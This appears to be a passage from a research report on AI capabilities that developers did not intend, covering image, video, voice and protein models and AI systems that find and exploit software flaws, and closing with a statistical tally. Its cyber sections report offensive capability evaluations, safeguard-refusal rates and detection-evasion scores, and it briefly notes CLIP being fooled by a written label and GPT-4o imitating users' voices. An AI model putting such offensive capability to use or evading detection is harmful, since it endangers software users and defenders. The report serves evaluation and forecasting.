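"Unintended" therefore describes a capability in a particular model. Programming was unintended in GPT-3, but OpenAI trained Codex to do it, so a claim that programming by AI was an accident needs to name the model. The label can also change when the developer does nothing to target the capability. If OpenAI had trained a larger GPT-3 on a new scrape of the web, without adding any code for the sake of programming, the new model's programming would still have been a by-product, but after GPT-3 it would no longer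 have been unforeseen.

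## Images, video, voice and proteins, 2021 to 2025

Most of the unintended capabilities described so far came from models trained on text, but models trained on images, video, sound and proteins have also developed skills their makers did not aim for.

### DALL·E and the sketch of a cat

In January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL·E, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Like GPT-3, it is a transformer that predicts one token at a time. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes how a separate network compressed each image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each chosen from 8,192 possible tokens. DALL·E read the caption, then predicted the 1,024 image tokens, starting at the top. It was trained on 250 million captioned images from the internet.

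Because DALL·E fills in a picture from the top, a user can supply the first rows and let it continue. The researchers gave it the top 15 rows of a photo of a cat, with the caption "the exact same cat on the top as a sketch on the bottom". DALL·E filled the other 17 rows with a sketch of a similar cat. With other captions, it could turn the picture grey, flip it upside down, or put the cat on a postage stamp.

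Such transformations had previously required specially built systems. OpenAI wrote in *DALL·E* (2021), "We did not anticipate that this capability would emerge", and added that it had not changed the network or the training to encourage it.

OpenAI did not explain why captioned images taught the skill, but a likely reason is that many pictures online contain two versions of the same thing. A picture may show a photo above a drawing made from it, or a design above a phone case that carries it. To predict the lower half of such a picture, a model has to use both the upper half and the caption. GPT-2 could have learned to translate similarly, from pages with a French phrase and its English version. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by retraining DALL·E without the paired pictures, as Briakou and colleagues did when they trained small versions of PaLM without translations.

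The skill was not very reliable. OpenAI found that DALL·E struggled to change only an animal's colour, which requires separating the animal from the background. For each published example, the company generated 512 images and had another model pick the best 32, so readers can learn little from the examples about how often a single attempt worked. OpenAI also tested DALL·E on Raven's progressive matrices, the picture puzzles in some IQ tests. It often solved puzzles that continued a simple pattern but almost none in the hardest set. Inverting the colours generally made its results worse, though this would make no difference to a person.

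DALL·E's image transformations count as a strict accident under this report's definition, because OpenAI neither targeted nor expected them and no outside prediction is on record. OpenAI found them before outsiders could use the model.

### What CLIP learned from captions

Along with DALL·E, OpenAI announced CLIP, the model that picked out DALL·E's best images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a text. Each training step used 32,768 images and their captions, and the task was to match each caption to its image. Training moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

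To classify a photo with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP gives each caption a score, s, for how well it matches the photo, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of caption j = e^s(j) ÷ Σ e^s(k), summed over all the captions k

If the scores for dog, cat and car are 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 1%. A user can make a new classifier just by writing new captions.

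These are the results of one of the larger CLIP models on tasks for which it had no specific training:

| Task | Accuracy | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the main object in a photo (ImageNet) | 75.3% | 0.1% |
| Recognising what a person in a video is doing | 76.2% | 1% |
| Naming the country where a photo was taken | 32.7% | 0.5% |
| Reading a handwritten digit (MNIST) | 87.2% | 10% |
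| Judging a film review from a picture of its text | 64.0% | 50% |
| Counting objects in a computer-generated scene | 24.3% | 12.5% |
| Judging the distance to the nearest car | 23.1% | 25% |

CLIP probably learned to read text from images containing words that also appeared in their captions. A simple classifier fitted to CLIP's image vectors correctly classified 80.8% of the pictured film reviews. Reading text does little to help a network predict ImageNet labels, and the same method scored only about 55% with most networks trained on them. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI soon showed that CLIP's reading ability could also cause errors. CLIP would classify an apple as an iPod if someone stuck a note saying "iPod" on it.

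CLIP was worse at recognizing handwritten digits than a very simple program that used only raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no similar images. They also compared two smaller models trained on the same number of images, one using images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and the other using images from their own wider collection. The Flickr model identified 48.6% of flower species, against 21.7% for the other model, but was worse at identifying cars. The researchers suggest that it did better on flowers because people photograph them a lot.

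Reading and geography are only partly by-products. OpenAI wanted CLIP to handle many tasks without further training, and it searched for images using 500,000 words and phrases to cover as many subjects as possible, though it did not choose images to teach either skill. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked results on existing benchmarks while developing CLIP, so they may have favoured designs that did well on those benchmarks. They expected a wide range of skills without knowing exactly which, and warned that a model of this kind can have many capabilities that become clear "only after testing for them".

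### Mazes for a video model

Google's Veo 3, released in July 2025, generates short videos from a text prompt and an optional starting image. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether it could do for vision what GPT-3 had done for language. They used the public version without further training. For each task, they supplied a picture as the first frame and described a video in which someone or something completes the task.

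They first tried 62 tasks 12 times each and judged the videos themselves. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photo every time, and had a robot pick up a hammer in a natural way half the time. It got a mouse through a maze to some cheese in 17% of attempts. The researchers then measured seven tasks more carefully, usually with ten attempts per picture:

| Task | Veo 3's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
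| Moving a circle through a 5×5 maze | 78% of mazes solved at least once in ten attempts | Veo 2, the previous version: 14% |
| Colouring in each object in a photo (segmentation) | Overlap of 0.74, best of ten attempts | Nano Banana, a Google image model: 0.73 |
| Completing a random pattern so that it is symmetrical | 68% correct on one attempt, with the best prompt | Worst of ten prompts: 4% |
| Tracing edges in a photo | 0.77 out of 1, best of ten attempts | Best specialised system: 0.90 |
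| Lining up one to nine animals without losing any | Up to 93% correct at least once in ten attempts | Guessing a number ten times: 69% |

For the mazes, a program followed the red circle through every frame and rejected the video if the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. The segmentation score is the area shared by the model's region and a human's outline, divided by the total area the two cover. For example, two 100-pixel regions that share 85 pixels score 85 ÷ 115, or 0.74. These photos were easy, with only one to three large objects. A video passed the symmetry test if at least one frame had every square the right colour.

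Allowing ten attempts makes Veo 3 look more dependable than it is. A model with a 14% chance of solving each maze per attempt would solve 78% of them at least once in ten attempts. In ordinary use, someone would have to check all ten videos to find a correct one. But a bad prompt can also hide a skill, as the symmetry results show. The segmentation score likewise rose from 0.66 to 0.74 when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because Veo 3 had trained on a lot of green-screen footage.

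Veo 3 failed at many other tasks. It could not tie a knot, find a word in a grid of letters, make balls move in the direction of arrows, or shade a scene by distance. It showed a falling glass landing upright without breaking. On puzzles that required rotating or reflecting an object, it did worse than chance. Taking the most common answer from several attempts made the results even worse, because the model consistently made the same mistake, often reflecting the object along the wrong axis.

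It is also unclear which system solved the puzzles, because Google's service uses a language model to rewrite prompts before Veo 3 receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudokus. But they found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the picture alone, so Veo 3 most likely solved those itself.

The researchers say that video models are not explicitly trained for any of these perceptual tasks except removing noise. Google has not published Veo 3's training data, however, and the chess case is a reason to treat this claim with caution. If the researchers are right, the skills are by-products of training, though people had partly foreseen them. In early 2024, Sherry Yang and colleagues argued in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* that video generation could become a general way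 to solve problems in the physical world, as text generation had for language. The skills are also a late discovery, since the tests were published about two months after the release.

Other researchers found the reasoning weaker. In *MMGR* (2025), Veo 3 scored between 39% and 52% on different sets of mazes, while OpenAI's Sora 2 scored no more than 10%. An OpenAI image model often reached the goal by redrawing the maze. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) therefore also scores the intermediate frames on whether the maze stays the same and the path obeys the rules. In *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), leading video models succeeded less than 25% of the time when a video had to follow logically from its instructions, and almost never when it had to be interactive.

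General image models have come closer to specialised ones at perception. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 was competitive with a specialised system at finding objects from a description, and that general models performed better on manga and other stylised art. The general models were less precise about depth and far slower, with one OpenAI model processing about 1.5 images a minute, compared with 828 for a specialised depth model.

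Within months of the Veo 3 results, researchers began to train for the skill. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) mentions early attempts to fine-tune video models on correct solutions. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) reports that, by November 2026, the best video models on one reasoning benchmark were those trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks as the reward. Coding agents, which solve the puzzles by writing programs, did even better.

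### GPT-4o and the user's voice

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, takes in and produces speech with a single network, instead of converting speech to text and back. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's safety, describes rare cases in which the model unexpectedly started speaking in the user's own voice, a by-product OpenAI did not want. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's.

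OpenAI linked some cases to short, often inaudible messages from the user, such as when someone coughed or was driving with a lot of background noise. It did not fully explain the behaviour, but the behaviour makes sense for a model that predicts what comes next in a recording. If the user's turn seems unfinished, the recording could plausibly continue with more speech in the user's voice.

OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned GPT-4o to speak in the voice of a sample placed in the model's instructions, so the model had to match a voice in its context. It sometimes copied the user's voice instead, without being asked, which OpenAI had not intended. People could have foreseen the general risk, because Google's AudioLM had continued recordings in the voices of unfamiliar speakers in 2022.

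More than 100 outside testers tried GPT-4o before OpenAI published the report, and the company found the problem during testing. It trained the model to use only preset voices made with actors, and added a second program that checks the output and stops it if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, this program caught every meaningful change of voice. About 4% of its alarms in English were false. The program blocks the behaviour, but the company acknowledged that the weakness was still in the model.

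### AlphaFold 2 and protein complexes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict that shape and trained it on single chains. But many proteins work in complexes of two or more chains, and the program had no way to accept a second chain.

Within days of DeepMind releasing the code in July 2021, outside scientists found ways around this. Yoshitaka Moriwaki, a researcher in Tokyo, joined two proteins into one long chain with a linker, a flexible string of extra amino acids. Minkyung Baek, who had worked on a rival program called RoseTTAFold, suggested leaving a gap in the numbering instead. AlphaFold 2 numbers the amino acids in a chain and uses the difference between two amino acids' numbers to measure how far apart they are along the chain. If the first protein ends at 150 and the second starts at 351, the network treats them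 as distant parts of one chain but can still place them side by side.

These methods probably worked because distant parts of a single chain pack together much as separate proteins do. *Improved prediction of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold2* (Bryant, Pozzati and Elofsson, 2022) used a gap in the numbering and reported acceptable predictions for 63% of the protein pairs tested.

DeepMind then trained a new version, AlphaFold-Multimer, on protein complexes and compared it with the linker method. The new version acceptably predicted the contact between two different proteins in about 70% of cases, compared with a little over 40% for the original program with a linker. The improvement was much smaller for complexes made of copies of one protein.

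Predicting complexes was a by-product of AlphaFold 2 that later became the target of AlphaFold-Multimer. DeepMind partly foresaw this, writing in the AlphaFold 2 paper that the same ideas should work for complexes in a future system. DeepMind had also noticed that the program could often predict the shape of a chain intertwined with copies of itself. But outsiders were the first to show that the existing program could handle two different proteins.

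### Structure in protein language models

AlphaFold 2 trained on protein shapes, but protein language models train only on sequences, which they read as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. In *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning to 250 million protein sequences*, Rives and colleagues (2021) hid some of the letters and trained models to fill them in.

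Knowing which amino acids touch in the folded protein helps a model guess hidden letters. Suppose that positions 12 and 80 are far apart in the chain but touch when it folds, and that they have opposite charges. If a mutation reverses the charge at 12, the protein may become unstable unless 80 changes too. In related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together, so a model guessing the hidden letter at 80 will do better if it uses the letter at 12.

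Rao and colleagues found in *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners* (2020) that some attention heads link positions that touch in the folded protein. They used only 20 proteins of known structure to work out how to combine the heads. The best model predicted contacts more accurately than a standard method that compares related sequences. Meta researchers later trained models with up to 15 billion parameters and added a network that turned their internal vectors into full three-dimensional structures. That network was trained on known structures, so its predictions are not purely a by-product of training on sequences.

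The models may have learned less about folding than these results suggest. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that one of Meta's models mainly stored which short fragments tend to occur together, without learning the physics that makes them fit.

The original protein language models were trained without any structures, but it was unsurprising that they learned information about structure. Biologists had used paired mutations to predict contacts for decades, and Rives and colleagues were looking for signs of structure and function. The closest comparison is the sentiment neuron, which OpenAI found in a model it had trained on reviews because it wanted to study sentiment.

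### Tasks contained in the data

By-products are not peculiar to text. In each of these cases, predicting the training data well required some other skill:

| Model | What it trained to do | Skill that helped |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | Predict the next piece of a captioned image | Drawing a second version of a picture |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | Reading words in images |
| Veo 3 | Generate realistic video | Keeping track of objects and walls |
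| GPT-4o | Continue a spoken conversation | Keeping a speaker's voice the same |
| AlphaFold 2 | Predict the shape of one chain | Fitting surfaces together |
| Protein language models | Fill in missing amino acids | Knowing which amino acids touch |

Models seem to pick up a wider range of unintended skills when their training data is more varied. Pictures and videos from the internet show people doing thousands of different things, and models trained on them learned many different skills. AlphaFold 2 was trained on one kind of problem, and its extra skill was closely related to the one DeepMind wanted. CLIP's trouble with handwritten digits fits this pattern, as does removing data on dangerous viruses from the training sets of some biological models.

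The form of a model's output also affects how researchers can find what it has learned, as it did with the narrow systems before 2017. A protein language model outputs only amino acids, so researchers had to look inside the network to find what it had learned about protein structure.

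## Finding and exploiting software flaws, 2023 to 2026

By 2026, developers were deliberately training their models to program. Much of the ability a model needs to repair a program also helps it break into one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model so good at attacking software that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic said it had not trained the model to do this. This is the clearest recent example of a developer reporting a dangerous capability as a by-product, although outsiders can check only part of the company's account.

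### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that could let someone make the program do things its makers did not intend. For example, a video player might crash whenever it opens a certain kind of damaged file. Producing such a file shows that the mistake is real, but a crash is often just a nuisance. An exploit uses the mistake to benefit an attacker, perhaps by making the player run the attacker's commands.

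The second job is usually much harder, because an exploit has to get past the several layers of protection in modern software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that showing a flaw exists does not show that an attacker could do any harm with it. Attackers need both skills, while defenders can do a lot just by finding flaws, since they only have to fix them. A working exploit still helps defenders by proving that a reported flaw is serious.

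Researchers often test these skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025.

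### From side effect to training target at OpenAI

OpenAI at first described its models' security skills as a side effect of general progress. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (December 2025), it wrote that general improvements "also translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity". Scores on one of its main security tests had jumped with three programming models in a row. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach "High" on its scale of cyber risk. A model rated High removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish.

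People still did much of the work at that stage. OpenAI describes how security engineer Andrew MacPherson used one of these models to study a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Simply asking the model to analyse the flaw did not work. He then guided it through the usual steps of a security investigation, and within a week they had found previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex seven weeks after GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the first model the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It was also the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber risk, though only as a precaution.

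Direct training did not produce an obvious leap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the new model only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges when a challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. On a test of flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for the older model. The launch announcement shows a larger gain on capture-the-flag challenges, from 67.4% to 77.6%. The training may have made the model more consistent without much improving its best performance. Consistency still matters to an attacker, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's security tests.

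### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it generally, citing the "large increase in capabilities". Instead, it gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to the model to find and repair flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of the model. Researchers gave Mythos Preview a program's source code on a computer with no internet connection, and a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. It found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. Because nobody had written about these flaws, it cannot have memorised them from its training data. Anthropic engineers with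 no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working exploit the next morning.

Anthropic sent its most serious findings to outside specialists before reporting them to the software's maintainers. The specialists had reviewed 198 reports, and in 89% of them they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired at the time of the announcement, so Anthropic withheld the details, and outsiders could not check most of the findings for themselves.

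The best-known result comes from a test on the web browser Firefox. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the browser, which Mozilla then repaired. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. The test left out some of the browser's protections, so these exploits alone could not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

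Other tests compared the same two models:

| Test | What the figures count | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs, about 7,000 starting points | Crashes at the two least serious of five levels | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| The same programs | Complete control of the program, the most serious level | 0 | 10 |
| The AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company | Average number of steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
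| ExploitGym, 898 known flaws | Working exploits within two hours | 15 | 157 |
| Firefox | Working exploits | 2 | 181 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many simple crashes as Opus 4.6, but it built about ten times as many working exploits on ExploitGym and about 90 times as many on Firefox. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

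### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They credit general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to work for a long time without help), which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

General improvements could plausibly cause a jump this large, because errors compound over the many steps of an exploit, as they do in step-by-step reasoning. Suppose an exploit takes 50 steps, and one failure ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.5% of its attempts, and a model that gets each step right 99.3% of the time will finish about 70%. (These numbers are invented, and a real model can sometimes go back and correct a mistake.)

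The test results fit this explanation fairly well, since earlier models could often start an exploit but not finish it. Cheng and colleagues report that every model they compared could trigger known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview built complete exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, a count that includes attempts in which the test software sent it extra prompts, such as encouragement to continue. One other model built two, but only with the help of proprietary software, and the rest built none.

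The rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Mythos Preview directly on security tasks. This is speculation from outside the company, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. A computer can check whether an attack worked, so the reward is easy to define, and there is a vast amount of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had suitable exercises, because it regularly tests its models for dangerous security skills. The model's gains were enormous in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other subjects. Sudden gains in a single subject often come from training on that subject, as happened when developers began to train models on competition mathematics.

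The unevenness is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If exploits need long chains of correct steps, a general improvement will raise exploit scores more than scores on shorter tasks. Training a model directly on security can also produce only a modest gain, as it did when OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find flaws, although Mythos Preview's large gain was in exploiting them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Mythos 5, describes the training data as a mixture of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Neither that description nor the chapter on cybersecurity mentions whether Anthropic trained the model on security tasks. Anthropic has said more about less dangerous models. It describes Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", and its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that any cyber skill probably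 comes from the model's general capabilities. The lack of a similar sentence for Mythos 5 does not prove that Anthropic trained it on security tasks, but Anthropic's denial in April covers only Mythos Preview.

The word "explicitly" also leaves open whether the training included some security work. Training a model to program could easily include exercises in repairing security flaws, which would teach it much of what it needs to exploit them. Anthropic could fairly call these exercises training in programming.

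Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws was more likely than not a by-product of its training. Only Anthropic knows what the model was trained on, and the company's statement is fairly plain. A fuller account of the training could still change this conclusion, as a single sentence about training data did for chess.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, any developer whose models get much better at programming will also get models that are better at attacking software, whether it wants them or not. If the skill came from direct training instead, a developer could choose not to provide that training, but rivals could produce the skill on purpose, perhaps with smaller and cheaper models. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, and the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models,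 according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's quick progress does not help decide between the two explanations, because OpenAI had been improving its models in general and had also begun to train them on security.

### How surprising the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares the jump with earlier progress. It combines about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test building exploits, into a single index and fits a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, so at the earlier rate of progress, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April.

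The 90% interval for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Because the intervals overlap, Mythos Preview may not have been much further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5, although Epoch AI is confident that it is much better at building exploits. Some sceptics had thought the two models were about equal, partly because they relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

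It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations that had used the model or were otherwise notable in this area. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even without better tools. The security start-up AISLE also claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

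Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

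People had foreseen the general development, but not how soon it would come. OpenAI first published its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities, including cyber ones, in December 2023, when models were far below this level. Two years later it wrote that its models' security skills would keep improving. No one seems to have predicted that a model would go from almost never building a Firefox exploit to doing so routinely within a few months.

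Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting flaws was therefore partly foreseen. It was also at least partly targeted, because Anthropic was deliberately improving the model's programming, which favoured the skill. If the company also trained the model to attack software, the skill was fully targeted. It was not a strict accident on either count. Anthropic found the skill before giving outsiders access, which gave software makers some time to repair flaws before similar models became widely available. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected such models to be widespread within 6 to 12 months.

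### The December 2026 tests

The AI Security Institute has had to keep building harder tests. It calls them cyber ranges: simulated networks of computers that a model must work its way through to reach a goal. The first in this series, The Last Ones, would take a person about 20 hours. These are the results on three of the ranges:

| Range | How well protected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly, with a planted route for the attacker to find | April 2026: Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts |
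| Doing Life | Some basic defences, with a planted route | June 2026: no model had finished |
| Zero Energy | Stronger defences, with no planted route | December 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 attempts |

The last result comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). For Zero Energy, the Institute built a company network, reviewed its security, and left the models to look for a way in. It had not planted one, so it did not know whether one existed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

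GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security staff were watching the network and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The institute also tested the models with their safeguards switched off. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

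Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reported that the institute had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". OpenAI had less reason to be surprised, because in August it had said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High on its scale. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help.

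Astra's skill is harder to call a by-product than Mythos Preview's, because OpenAI had begun in February to train models to find flaws. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also came after that change, never got through Zero Energy. Either OpenAI gave Astra much more security training than it gave Sol, or a good part of the improvement came from general progress, which is how OpenAI had explained its models' improvement a year earlier.

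## Counting the cases

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI capabilities were unintended. AI Impacts' list of unexpected solutions and the list of emergent abilities that Rishi Bommasani helped compile record surprises, but they leave out the capabilities that developers planned, so they can't show what share were unintended. The count below, made for this report, scores 21 capabilities on the three questions from the first section.

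### Twenty-one capabilities

Each row scores the earliest system that the preceding sections describe as having the skill. Chess is therefore scored for Deep Blue rather than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and conversation for Google's Meena rather than GPT-3. If a system's developers set out to produce a capability, their goal counts as a prediction of it.

| Capability | System and year | Targeted? | Foreseen? | Found before release? |
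|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image recognition | ImageNet contest winner, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speech recognition | Systems trained on transcripts, by 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural translation | Systems trained on paired texts, by 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Go | AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untrained translation pairs | Google's multilingual model, 2016 | Partly | Partly | Yes |
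| Sentiment | OpenAI's review model, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarising | GPT-2, 2019 | No | Partly | Yes |
| Conversation | Meena, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In-context learning | GPT-3, 2020 | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Coding | GPT-3, 2020 | No | No | Partly |
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-3, 2020 | No | No | No |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image generation | DALL·E, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
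| Image transformation | DALL·E, 2021 | No | No | Yes |
| Protein complexes | AlphaFold 2, 2021 | No | Partly | Partly |
| Instruction following | InstructGPT, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition mathematics | Reasoning models such as o1 and R1-Zero, 2024–25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visual reasoning in video | Veo 3, 2025 | No | Partly | No |
| Finding software flaws | OpenAI's programming models, 2025 | Partly | Partly | Partly |
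| Building exploits | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The makers targeted 11 of the 21 capabilities, partly targeted four, and did not target six. Only three of those six (coding, step-by-step reasoning and image transformation) were also unforeseen, which makes them accidents in the strict sense.

| Period | Capabilities | By-products | By-products, if "partly" counts as "no" | Strict accidents |
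|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2016 | 6 | 0 | 1 (17%) | 0 |
| 2017 to 2026 | 15 | 6 (40%) | 9 (60%) | 3 (20%) |
| Whole period | 21 | 6 (29%) | 10 (48%) | 3 (14%) |

If "partly" also counted as "no" on the question of foresight, all ten cases would qualify as accidents. That seems too generous for cases such as zero-shot translation, which another team had attempted before Google did.

Two of the by-products, GPT-2's summarising and GPT-3's coding, were barely capabilities when they first appeared. Without those two rows, by-products since 2017 fall to four of 13 (31%) and strict accidents to two of 13 (15%).

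All six clear by-products date from 2019 or later. This fits the explanation that broad training data and open-ended output produce more unplanned skills, but the numbers are small. If the six by-products were scattered at random among the 21 rows, all would land in the last 15 about 9% of the time. Researchers may also have missed some by-products in the early systems.

Developers knew about all 11 targeted capabilities before release, but they wholly or partly missed five of the other 10. This is unsurprising, because developers test for what they are trying to build.

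### An estimate for the next capability

Suppose that each new capability has the same unknown probability, p, of being a by-product. A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before looking at any cases. After k by-products in n cases, the probability of each value of p is proportional to:

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The chance that the next case is a by-product is the average of p, weighted by that expression:

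∫ p^(k+1) (1 − p)^(n−k) dp ÷ ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dp = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived this formula in the 18th century. It gives the same answer as adding one imaginary by-product and one imaginary planned capability to the data, then calculating the share that are by-products. Since 2017, six of 15 cases were by-products, which gives 7 ÷ 17, or 41%.

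The same weighting gives a range for p. Each 90% interval below leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the probability.

| Group | Cases | Estimate for the next case | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-products up to 2016 | 0 of 6 | 13% | 1% to 35% |
| By-products since 2017 | 6 of 15 | 41% | 23% to 61% |
| The same, if "partly" counts as "no" | 9 of 15 | 59% | 39% to 77% |
| By-products, whole period | 6 of 21 | 30% | 16% to 47% |
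| The same, if "partly" counts as "no" | 10 of 21 | 48% | 31% to 65% |
| Strict accidents since 2017 | 3 of 15 | 24% | 9% to 42% |
| Strict accidents, whole period | 3 of 21 | 17% | 6% to 32% |

The figures since 2017 are the better guide to future systems because most of those systems will also train on broad data. They suggest that roughly half of notable new capabilities, give or take at least 20 percentage points, will be by-products and perhaps a quarter will be strict accidents.

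These intervals cover only the uncertainty from having few cases. They are valid only if the 21 rows are a fair sample, the cases are independent and the scores are right, and all three conditions are doubtful.

### What would change the share

The totals depend heavily on which system is chosen for each row. If the table scored the first general-purpose model to show each skill, translation would move to GPT-2 and conversation to GPT-3, and both would become by-products. Chess would move to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and become a "partly". The total for the whole period would rise from six by-products to eight, or from ten to 13 with the partial cases. If the table instead scored the first program of any kind, the total would fall to two at most, because engineers had already built special systems for summarising, writing code, solving problems in steps and altering images. In that sense, few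 of these skills were new to computers, but they had not appeared before in a system that nobody had built for them.

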